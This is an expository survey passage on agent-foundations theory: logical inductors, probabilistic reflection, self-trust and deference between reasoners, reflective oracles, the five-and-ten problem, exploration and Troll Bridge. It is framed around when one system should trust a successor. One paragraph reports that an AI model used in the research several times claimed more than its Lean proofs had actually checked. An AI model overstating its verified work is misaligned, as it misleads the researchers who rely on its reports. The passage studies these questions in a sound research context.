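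The problem of old evidence is about inventing theories. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, but they still counted it as strong support for general relativity when Einstein showed that his theory explained the difference. An ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis from the beginning and so has already used all the old evidence. A logical inductor does a little better, because it keeps adding traders that may find new patterns in old data. But it finds them by going through every possible program, so we learn very little from it about how to think of a good theory.

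The remaining problem is efficiency. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest choosing a narrow subject and a small collection of fast traders, then using standard approximation methods to find prices that nearly balance. They compare this to Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that no computer can carry out, but which shares its basic idea with many practical methods for combining the forecasts of several experts. The theorems about the full algorithm do not show whether such a small market would learn useful logical patterns, so this would have to be tested by experiment.

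### Other ways to estimate what is true

In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel judge estimates by their average squared error on questions drawn from a known probability distribution, such as random formulas of a given length. For example, an estimate of 0.3 for a true statement has a squared error of 0.49. A polynomial-time estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time estimator has a noticeably lower average squared error as the questions get larger. Kosoy and Appel show that such estimators exist for some classes of problems and obey close counterparts of the laws of probability. This standard is useful when A faces many questions of the same kind, but it requires a distribution over the questions, which a logical inductor does not.

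Neither approach explains how a particular argument should change an estimate. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu take up that question in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). They propose a heuristic estimator that would take a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it, and return a best guess that may change with each new argument. It would treat two quantities as independent until an argument shows otherwise.

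For example, about one number in ten near 22,000 is prime. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime in about 1 in 100 cases. But a large prime n is odd, so n + 2 is odd too, which raises the estimate to 2 in 100. Considering remainders after division by 3 lowers it to 1.5 in 100, and similar arguments for 5, 7 and larger primes lower it to about 1.3 in 100. Each estimate is reasonable given the arguments considered so far, although all but the last are wrong.

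Mathematicians often make such estimates, but it is hard to say exactly which arguments should count. Someone could bias an estimate by presenting only the arguments that favour one direction, much as the troll does with proofs. Christiano, Neyman and Xu list properties that a good heuristic estimator should have and show that no existing candidate has them all. Their main open problem is whether any algorithm can accept the sound arguments without also accepting misleading ones.

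## What a reasoner can believe about its own and others' future beliefs

A logical inductor's probabilities should be better tomorrow than today, because by then it will have seen more theorems and simulated more traders. To rely on those later probabilities, it needs something like the general trust in its own reasoning that Löb's theorem rules out for a proof-based agent. This trust is possible because a reasoner that uses probabilities can be very slightly wrong about its own beliefs without contradicting itself.

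### A language that contains its own probabilities

Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain its own truth predicate, a formula that holds of exactly the true sentences. If it contained one, the diagonal lemma would supply a liar sentence, equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not true. Logicians have avoided this either by discussing truth only in a second, richer language or by classing some sentences as neither true nor false, though the second approach also leaves many non-paradoxical sentences undefined. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents an approach by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz that replaces truth with probability.

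Let P(φ) be the probability a reasoner gives φ, and let P('φ') be the expression inside its language that refers to this number. Ideally, the reasoner would be certain of exactly the true statements about its probabilities:

> a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why no coherent reasoner can satisfy this principle. Let G be a sentence equivalent to P('G') < 1. If P(G) is below 1, then by the principle the reasoner is certain that P('G') < 1. It is therefore certain of G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, the reasoner is certain that P('G') < 1, so by the principle P(G) is below 1.

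Christiano and colleagues keep only one direction:

> if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Now P(G) can be 1. The reasoner is then certain that its probability for G is below 1 but above 0.999, above 0.999999, and so on. It is mistaken, since the probability is exactly 1, but the error is smaller than any positive fraction.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced the result, gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." A reasoner that assigned the statement 40 per cent would be certain that this probability was above 35 per cent, and so that the statement was false. If it assigned 20 per cent, it would be certain that the statement was true. The only consistent answer is exactly 30 per cent, an intermediate value that a truth predicate cannot assign. The reasoner is then certain that its probability lies between 29.999 and 30.001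 per cent, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is a tiny bit below 30.

The proof that such a P exists is another fixed-point argument. Every coherent assignment of probabilities can be described by a list of true statements of the form a < P('φ') < b. A theorem related to Brouwer's guarantees that some assignment gives probability 1 to every statement on its own list. The proof does not show how to calculate this assignment, and according to the announcement, overcoming the Löbian obstacle still requires a computable version of the result and a worked example of a self-modifying agent. P also cannot assign probability 1 to the general claim that it obeys the reflection principle, because that would bring back a contradiction.

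Even a modest requirement of exactness brings back the paradox. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the rule "if I am certain of φ, then I am certain that I am certain of φ", for a reasoner that is certain of whatever it can prove. Let λ be the sentence "I am not certain of λ".

1. Suppose the reasoner is certain of λ. By the rule, it is certain that it is certain of λ, so it is also certain that λ is false. A coherent reasoner cannot be certain of both.
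2. So the reasoner is not certain of λ. This is what λ asserts, so the reasoner has proved λ.
3. The reasoner is therefore certain of λ after all.

Under Christiano and colleagues' principle, a reasoner that is certain of φ need only be certain that its probability for φ is above 0.999, above 0.999999 and so on. This is not quite enough for step 1.

### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

As Armstrong noticed, probabilistic agents escape the Löbian obstacle because Löb's theorem fails when "is provable" is replaced with "has probability at least 0.9". That version would imply that a reasoner that proves "if P('φ') ≥ 0.9, then φ" also proves φ.

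Let φ be 0 = 1. The reasoner can prove that 0 ≠ 1, so it can also prove that it gives 0 ≠ 1 a probability above 0.9. If it knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that P('0 = 1') is below 0.1. It can then prove "If P('0 = 1') ≥ 0.9, then 0 = 1", because it can prove that the first half is false. But 0 = 1 is not provable, so this version of Löb's theorem is false. The same argument fails for provability in PA, because PA would have to prove that 0 = 1 has no proof, and so prove its own consistency.

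The counterexample removes an objection, but it assumes a system that can prove these facts about its own probabilities and doesn't construct one. It doesn't show that an agent using such a system would accept good successors and reject bad ones. The agent would also need to be able to calculate its probabilities, as a logical inductor can.

### How a logical inductor prices statements about itself

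An inductor's prices are computable, so arithmetical sentences can refer to them. For each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence equivalent to "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 0.5". If its price that day is 0.4, the sentence is true, and a trader can pay 40 cents for a share that will be worth $1 once the deductive process has checked the price. If the price is 0.6, the sentence is false, and a trader can sell a worthless share for 60 cents. Trading therefore pushes the price toward 0.5.

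The sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 0.5" is true if its price is below 0.5 and false otherwise, so a trader that bought at every price below 0.5 and sold at 0.5 or above would always be right. The continuity rule forbids this abrupt switch. A trader may instead buy one share at any price up to 0.499, sell one at any price from 0.501, and change its order smoothly in between, ordering nothing at 0.5. Other traders can do the same with narrower bands, and together they force the price ever closer to 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any p between 0 and 1, the price of "today's price of this sentence is below p" approaches p.

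When p is 0.8, the price of the sentence "this sentence's price will be below p" ends up so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can tell which side of 0.8 it will fall on. The price must also look fair, because traders would buy if it seemed to fall below 0.8 more than 80 per cent of the time. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend has a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that at 10 a.m. tomorrow the person will give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent. If the person grows confident that the claim is true, it becomes false, and vice versa, so their belief hovers around 80 per cent.

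The sentence L behind Löb's theorem, "if this sentence is provable, then keeping the gates shut is safe", becomes harmless in the same way if we replace "is provable" with "has a price above 0.9 today". If keeping the gates shut is provably unsafe, the new L is true exactly when its price is at most 0.9. L is then another paradoxical sentence whose price approaches 0.9, and we can't conclude anything about the gates from it.

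For ordinary sentences, an inductor learns what its own prices are. Take any sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that an efficient program can write out, and lower and upper bounds aₙ and bₙ that an efficient program can calculate from the prices. The introspection theorem concerns the price on day n of the sentence "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ":

- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between the bounds by a margin of at least δₙ, that price is above 1 − εₙ;
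- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside them by at least δₙ, that price is below εₙ.

The margins δₙ may shrink towards 0 in any way that an efficient program can calculate, and the errors εₙ then also shrink towards 0. If the price of "B is safe on forecast n" is about 0.75 on each day n, an inductor will eventually be almost certain that today's price is between 0.7 and 0.8. The theorem doesn't cover prices within δₙ of a bound, and the prices of the paradoxical sentences are in that range.

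An inductor over PA comes to trust PA and stronger theories. For example, if ZFC is consistent, the inductor learns to expect that no proof within any computable length bound derives a contradiction from ZFC. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that trusting a formal theory is different from trusting oneself.

### Trusting one's own later prices

Let f(n) be some day after day n, such as 2n, and let Eₙ be the inductor's expected value on day n, calculated from that day's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that today's price approaches the price the inductor expects to have later:

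> Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ)).

If the inductor thinks its later price is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, today's price should be about 0.6, the average of the two. But a reasoner can meet this condition without having reason to trust its later price. If it planned to toss a coin and move its price to 0.9 or 0.3 depending on the result, its present price would still equal the average, but its later price would be less reliable than its present one.

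The self-trust theorem connects the later price to the truth:

> Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)).

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and pₙ is any threshold an efficient program can calculate from the prices. Ind is a gradual switch. It is 0 if the later price is at or below the threshold and 1 if the later price is clearly above it, and it rises steadily in a narrow band in between. The sign ≳ means that the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from an error that shrinks to 0 as n grows. If the inductor gives a real chance to the later price being above the threshold, we can divide by that chance, and the theorem then says roughly:

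> probability now of φ, given that the later price of φ will be above p ≳ p.

For example, suppose today's price of "B is safe on forecast n" is 0.6, and the inductor thinks there is an even chance that the price will later be well above 0.9. It must then give a probability of at least about 0.45 to B being safe and the later price being above 0.9. So although it is doubtful about B today, it accepts that if it later becomes 90 per cent sure that B is safe, there will be at least a 90 per cent chance that it is right.

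The switch has to be gradual because of paradoxical sentences. Let φₙ be "the price of this sentence on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, φₙ is false by definition, so giving it a probability of 0.5 in that case would be a mistake, and a logical inductor gives it a probability close to 0. But if the inductor learns only that the later price will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives φₙ a probability of about 0.5. The inductor can therefore trust its later prices in general and still correctly disagree with them about a paradoxical sentence.

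Löb's theorem does not apply here because it concerns a theory that proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Self-trust is instead an approximate relation among prices, and traders enforce it. PA does not have to prove that high prices are right, and for the paradoxical sentences it proves that some high prices would be wrong.

Like the other theorems about logical inductors, this one holds only in the limit, and it is about beliefs rather than actions. If A accepts tomorrow's price for "opening gate 3 is safe", A has no guarantee that whoever acts on that price tomorrow will still care about the dam or choose well among the gates. The theorem also covers only the inductor's own later prices, so it does not apply to B if somebody else built B.

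### When another reasoner deserves trust

Philosophers ask a similar question about deferring to doctors, weather forecasters and other experts. A simple answer, called Reflection, is to adopt an expert's probabilities once you learn them. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, point out that this fails when the expert is unsure whether its own probabilities are the expert ones. Once you learn the expert probabilities, you know what they are and the expert doesn't, so you can't simply copy its uncertainty.

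One repair is to adopt the probabilities the expert would have if it also learned what its own probabilities are. But this allows you to defer to an expert that is always wrong. Suppose that one of two gates is faulty, and the expert always gives an 80 per cent probability that the fault is in the working gate. If it learned its own probabilities, it could work out which gate is faulty, so it passes the repaired test. But if it acts on those probabilities without learning what they are, it will send the engineers to the wrong gate every time.

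Dorst and colleagues propose a condition they call total trust. Let X be any quantity, such as the amount of electricity a gate setting will produce. You totally trust an expert if, for every X and every number t,

> your expected value of X, given that the expert's expected value of X is at least t, is at least t.

They prove that total trust is equivalent to preferring, in every possible decision, to let the expert choose for you rather than choosing by your own current probabilities. A faces this choice when it decides whether to let B operate the gates. Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own by every reasonable measure of accuracy, if "reasonable" is understood broadly.

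The expert's numbers don't have to be right. *Local Trust* describes a weather forecaster, Alice, who is slightly overconfident:

| Alice's forecast of rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 time in 15 | always |
| 75% | 1 time in 3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2 times in 5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1 time in 5 | never |

Without a forecast, you would give rain a probability of 40 per cent. If you learn only that Alice's forecast is at least 75 per cent, your probability rises to 75 per cent, which meets the condition. If you learn that her forecast is exactly 75 per cent, your probability should be 70 per cent.

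Suppose a bet wins $27 if it rains and loses $73 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 73 per cent. Alice will take it when her forecast is 75 per cent, which loses you $3 on average, and when she is certain of rain, which wins you $27. Letting her decide wins you an average of 80 cents over all her forecasts, whereas on your own you would refuse the bet and get nothing. If you could hear her forecast first and correct it, you would bet only when she was certain and win an average of $1.80. So an adviser can be worth deferring to even if you could improve on its advice, although A may be unable to make such corrections if it can't follow B's reasoning in time.

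Trusting an adviser's probability for every statement is not enough for trusting its decisions. Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample by computer, which we can retell as a blockage in one of three channels of the reservoir. The adviser's probabilities depend on where the blockage really is:

| Blocked channel | Adviser's probabilities for channels 1, 2 and 3 | Your probability | Gain from a new gate setting |
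|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 0.17 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | 0.56 | −3 |
| 3 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.27 | −13 |

Whenever you learn that the adviser's probability for some statement is at least t, your probability for it is also at least t, and the same holds for conditional probabilities. But wherever the blockage is, the adviser expects the new setting to bring a gain (6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the location), while you expect a loss of 0.26. So you shouldn't let the adviser choose.

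By itself, the self-trust theorem has this weakness because it is about probabilities of statements, but Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a version for expected values. This version implies that if an inductor conditions on its later expected value of a quantity being above t, its current expected value of that quantity is at least about t. So in the limit, a logical inductor comes close to total trust in its later self, at least for quantities that an efficient program can describe.

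### People and AI systems as two inductors

Demski is trying to extend this to two different inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing the progress of AI. He wants to know when the first should trust the second. He has put aside some of his earlier work on perfecting decision theory to work on this model, which is a little closer to what happens at AI companies.

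In 2026, Demski and Anson Berns began translating Dorst and colleagues' results into the theory of logical induction, to get a formal criterion for trustworthiness. They then examined whether particular designs met it, with Berns focusing on negative results and Demski on positive ones. The translation can't be exact, because an expert that meets the original criterion and is certain of something must also be certain that it is certain. This is the rule that led to a contradiction when reasoners could discuss their own certainty. Two inductors can at best trust each other up to small errors.

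The two researchers worked mostly by talking to AI models, chiefly Claude Opus 4.8, and asked Claude to check everything in Lean. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that this statement matches the accompanying English or is a good model of people and AI. When Demski released the material, he had not read the Lean proofs or the theorem statements. He had instead questioned the AI about them and worked through the informal arguments himself, and several times this uncovered a large gap between what the AI claimed and what Lean had checked. He expected more gaps and planned to write out the results in his own words before publishing them properly. Until then, the project is better evidence that the question can be made precise than for any particular answer.

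Demski lists several simplifications in the model. Its agents would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and they don't choose the policy they would have wanted to commit to in advance. The model also leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies, which are predictions that come true because somebody acted on them. It covers only what a system should aim for and how people should give it feedback, not whether training would produce a system with that aim.

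### Predicting other reasoners exactly

Inductors settle for approximate knowledge of one another. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that allows exact predictions among programs that are all predicting each other. A question to the oracle consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a number p. M may toss coins and may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer

- "yes" if the chance that M outputs 1 is above p;
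- "no" if the chance that M outputs 0 is above 1 − p.

If neither holds, it may answer as it likes, including at random.

Because the oracle may give either answer when a probability exactly equals the threshold, it can handle a machine that does the opposite of the oracle's answer. Suppose M asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle said "yes" more than half the time, M would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would have to say "no" every time, which is a contradiction. Assuming it said "yes" less than half the time leads to a similar contradiction. But if the oracle says "yes" with probability exactly ½, M outputs 1 with probability ½, and either answer is allowed. The price of a paradoxical sentence settles near its threshold for a similar reason.

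No program can calculate, for every question, the chance that the oracle says "yes", even to within ¼. If one could, another program, D, could use it to estimate the chance of a "yes" to the question "is D's chance of outputting 1 above ½?", then output 0 if the estimate was above ½ and 1 otherwise. D uses no randomness, so the oracle must answer this question correctly every time. If D outputs 1, the oracle always says "yes", so the estimate is at least ¾ and D outputs 0. If D outputs 0, the oracle always says "no", so the estimate is at most ¼ and D outputs 1. M avoids this contradiction because it receives only the oracle's answers, not the exact chances behind them. A program can approximate some reflective oracles by revising its answers forever, but it cannot determine when an answer has become final.

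Reflective oracles solve an old problem about learning in games. In the 1990s, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with a probability for each strategy their opponents might be using, and then update by Bayes' rule. Such players learn to predict each other if they have a "grain of truth", meaning that each initially gave some probability to what the others actually do. This is hard to arrange because players who consider every computable strategy usually have best responses that are not computable, and so they give no probability to what the others do. But when players consider every strategy that a program with a reflective oracle could follow, each has a best response that is also such a strategy, so the others give it some probability from the start.

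Cole Wyeth and colleagues strengthened the foundations of this theory in 2025. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends it, starting from Hutter's AIXI, which treats its own policy as separate from the world it is learning about. The new agents are part of the world they predict, so they forecast their own actions as well as their observations and are uncertain about both. Idealised versions can form consistent predictions of one another, including predictions about predictions at every level. An agent that has learned to predict itself can also reason about others that run similar algorithms, which leads to forms of cooperation that are impossible for agents that treat themselves as separate from the world. These agents start from Solomonoff's prior, which no computer can calculate, so like reflective oracles they are an ideal for practical agents to approximate.

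## Turning beliefs about one's own actions into choices

An agent that can predict its own action still has to compare it with the actions it will not take. The reservoir program A may need to know how much electricity opening gate 2 would produce, even though its code and the forecast already determine that it will open gate 1. If A is certain that it won't open gate 2, it can't use conditional probabilities, because the probability of any outcome given that action is 0/0. Logical implication doesn't help either, because an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false, so "if A opens gate 2, the turbines stop" and "if A opens gate 2, output doubles" are both true.

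A's safety rule avoids this difficulty. It requires a proof only about the action A takes, so the first half of the sentence is true. But A also tries to generate as much electricity as it can, so it must compare alternatives.

### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own code and the code of its environment, which pays out the value of whichever bill it takes. It spends a long time searching for a proof that taking the $5 leads to one amount and taking the $10 leads to a smaller amount. If it finds such a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

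This looks safe, since the $10 is worth more. But let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. If the search is long enough, the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's theory can prove this by examining the two programs.
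4. By Löb's theorem, the theory therefore proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The proof is valid and P is true, but P is true only because the agent acts on the proof. Researchers call such a proof spurious for this reason. Letting the agent search longer doesn't help, because it still finds the same proof.

The agent could instead look for any proof about what both actions yield, trying the shortest first, and take the better action. In this simple case, it would find the non-spurious proof that the $10 bill is worth $10. But Slepnev (2012) points out in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that the non-spurious proof may be the longer one. If the surroundings carry out a complicated calculation before paying the $10, that proof has to follow the calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it. Slepnev also constructs an agent that checks proofs supplied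 by another program, which can make the agent take the worse option using only valid proofs.

Making the agent slightly unsure of its action doesn't help much either. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects disaster if it goes right, because it would be malfunctioning in every such case it can imagine. If that is its only reason for going left, it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

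### Taking every action sometimes

A logical inductor can make the same mistake without proving anything. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) considers an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem every day. The agent uses the inductor's prices to estimate how much it will get if it takes each bill, then takes the bill with the higher estimate. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10. The agent takes the $5, so the first bet is correct, and the second is cancelled because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader loses nothing, so it can make the same bets every day.

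This is a worst case, and in such a simple problem the inductor could use a proof of what each bill is worth. But agents need inductors mainly for problems where no such proof is available.

The usual fix is to make the agent take each action with some small probability ε, however bad it looks. If ε is 1 per cent, the agent takes the $10 at least once in every hundred days on average. The misleading trader then loses money until it runs out, and the agent learns to take the $10 almost all the time. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those days as a special case and learn nothing about the others. One way to ensure this is to make the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. Proof-based agents have a similar "chicken rule", which makes them take any action they prove they won't take. A consistent agent therefore never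 proves that it won't take the $10, which removes step 2 of the spurious proof.

An agent that explores keeps taking bad actions. *Density zero exploration* presents Garrabrant's idea of reducing this problem by exploring less and less often. If the agent explores with probability 1/n² on day n, it will explore fewer than two times in total on average, and a rich enough trader can outlast that. With probability 1/n, it explores only about 14 times on average in the first million days, but the total still grows without limit.

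Even that is not quite enough if the decisions on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on matter most, because a trader can mislead the agent on those days alone, and on average the agent explores on only two of them. The agent can fix this by spreading its exploration so that it explores an unlimited number of times in any infinite series of days that an efficient program can pick out. *A difficulty with density zero exploration* shows that this may fail if the agent has to wait too long to learn whether it explored. The method also fails if one action does permanent harm. For example, A cannot keep every gate shut in a flood from time to time to find out what happens.

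### When others react to the exploration

Exploration shows what happens when an agent takes an action unexpectedly, but the result can be very different when the agent takes that action as a rule. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it. But the interviewer would not hire an agent that steals whenever it would benefit.

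Garrabrant gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives a much larger reward for being predicted to take the $5. The reward could be, for example, $1,000 multiplied by the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the $5. The predictor knows exactly as much as the agent, so it can't tell when the agent will explore.

| What the agent usually does | Reward from the prediction | Total if it takes the $5 today | Total if it takes the $10 today |
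|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 on 99% of days | $990 | $995 | $1,000 |
| Takes the $10 on 99% of days | $10 | $15 | $20 |

Whatever the agent usually does, it finds from experience that taking the $10 earns it $5 more. It therefore learns to take the $10 and ends up with about $20 a day instead of about $995. For the same reason, it learns to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to copy it. The opponent does not foresee the agent's random defections, so the agent gains from them. By the time the opponent has learned to expect defection, the agent sees no connection between that expectation and its own choice.

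Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017) considers letting others predict when an agent will explore. But if the agent can predict this too, its beliefs about the other actions may again be worthless. And an agent that predictably cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives the other player an incentive to defect, so it would probably learn to defect.

Demski therefore suggests exploring policies instead of single actions. One such policy is to cooperate with a probability slightly higher than one's estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. An opponent that sees this policy has a reason to cooperate, although a shrewd one might defect for a while to try to teach the agent to be more generous. Demski would have an early stage of the agent's thinking choose the policy, so that others can predict the exploration but the agent cannot. This raises the question of how early that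 stage should be.

### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, a post by Demski presenting results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a case in which the chicken rule itself causes a problem. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. If the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", such as unsound logic, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10.

Take first an agent that crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10, and a troll that blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* contains the argument in a more abstract form:

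1. Suppose the agent crosses. It must have found a PA proof that crossing yields 10.
2. PA can check that search, so PA also proves that the agent crosses, and therefore that it gets 10.
3. The agent gets 10 only if PA is consistent. So PA proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem means that it is inconsistent.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge.

This argument can be carried out within PA, so the agent becomes certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed. Staying put is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proof, since it cannot prove that PA is consistent. But its certainty is strange, because the argument works backwards from the action to the proof search that would have caused it, and from there to an inconsistency in PA.

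An agent that weighs probabilities should do better, because it could accept a small risk that its logic is unsound. Suppose it is certain of whatever it can prove and takes the action with the higher expected utility, staying put in a tie. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

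1. Suppose Q is provable and the agent crosses.
2. The agent expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it did not cross for the higher expected utility. It crossed because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.

The agent never crosses. It would still refuse if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, because it is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion.

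Crossing at random some of the time does not correct this by showing the agent that the bridge holds. Random exploration is also a dumb reason to cross, so the troll blows up the bridge in that case too, and a similar proof works. According to the post, an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then stop when it finds the argument from Löb's theorem. The post leaves out the proof for this case, so it is less well established than the others.

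Troll Bridge is therefore meant to show that a long record of success may not protect a learning agent that also reasons about itself. A simple learner that does no logical reasoning may also fail to cross, if it tries the bridge only when exploring and gets blown up each time. But this is a sensible response to what it has seen, and if it had started out optimistic, it would have kept crossing forever. The agent that reasons logically refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs.

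Readers disagree about whether the agent's reasoning is faulty. One summarised the argument for the agent that needs a proof as "if I cross, I must have proved that I'm consistent, so I'm inconsistent", and thought it sounded sane. Demski replied that a chess player should judge a move by what it leads to, and that it would be circular to reject a move because only a bad player would make it and a bad player would go on to lose. This objection seems strongest against the agent that weighs probabilities, since only the argument itself suggests that crossing is dangerous.

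Removing the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which arise much more often than situations like Troll Bridge. Demski thinks a full account of what follows from an action the agent will not take might solve both problems. But Eisenstat's example was designed to defeat one such proposal, and Demski acknowledges that Troll Bridge may be too hard.

### Hypotheses that make promises

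*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. In each round, the agent chooses from a finite list of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define rewards for the options the agent didn't choose, which avoids the question of what they would have yielded.

The agent learns from hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward for taking it. The agent also estimates the reward it will get in each round, and it rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than this estimate. A test of a hypothesis is a round in which the agent takes the option that the hypothesis recommends. A hypothesis's record is the total reward from its tests minus the total it promised in those rounds.

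An agent is a bounded rational inductive agent (BRIA) if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- **Coverage.** If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, the record of that hypothesis must fall without limit over those rounds.

Neither condition is enough alone. An agent could avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, yet still choose badly. It could also meet the coverage condition by always estimating 1, since no hypothesis could predict a higher reward. Together, the conditions force the agent to follow hypotheses that predict high rewards and whose recommendations deliver them.

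Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis recommends an option and predicts its reward. It has an account that starts at zero and receives a small allowance every round. It bids the reward it predicts, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so it can eventually afford another test. But the total allowance given to all hypotheses per round shrinks towards zero on average, which limits how much the agent can overestimate its rewards.

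### A short run

Suppose A chooses between two gates that are both safe for the dam. Gate 1 always yields 0.6 and gate 2 always yields 0.2. Hypothesis H₁ recommends gate 1 and promises 0.6, while H₂ recommends gate 2 and promises 0.9. Each receives an allowance of 1/t after round t, and H₂ wins the tie in round 1.

| Round | H₂'s account | H₂'s bid | H₁'s bid | Gate opened | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
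| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.6 |

In round 2, for example, H₂ pays 0.9, gets back 0.2 and receives an allowance of 0.5, so its account falls from 1.2 to 1. By round 4 it can no longer afford its full promise. After that, it has to save its allowance until it can bid more than 0.6. The allowance keeps shrinking, so each wait is eventually about one and a half times as long as the one before.

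H₂ wins 17 of the first 1,000 rounds, and A's average reward over those rounds is 0.593. H₂'s record falls by 0.7 with each test and will keep falling, so A is justified in rejecting it. H₁ always keeps its promise, and after round 1 A's estimate is never below 0.6. By round 1,000, A has overestimated its reward by an average of only 0.007 a round.

The promises are essential because an agent may test different rules in rounds with different payoffs. Suppose the options are worth 0.1 and 0.4 in even rounds and 0.6 and 0.9 in odd rounds. If the agent tests "take the best option" only in even rounds and "take the worst option" only in odd rounds, the bad rule earns 0.6 per round and the good rule earns only 0.4. A hypothesis that recommends the best option can promise 0.4 in even rounds and 0.9 in odd rounds, so the agent can judge it fairly in either kind of round.

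### What a BRIA is sure to earn

Suppose an efficient program can pick out one option in each round t and a number Lₜ such that the agent gets at least Lₜ whenever it takes that option. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the long run,

> the BRIA's average reward ≥ the average of Lₜ.

The hypothesis that recommends this option and promises Lₜ has a record that can never fall below zero, so by the coverage condition the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least Lₜ. Because the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must be at least as high.

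In a repeated five-and-ten problem, with rewards of 0.5 for taking the $5 and 1 for taking the $10, a BRIA therefore takes the $10 in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. A hypothesis on which the $10 is worthless cannot prevent this, because another hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 for taking it, and the agent has to test that prediction.

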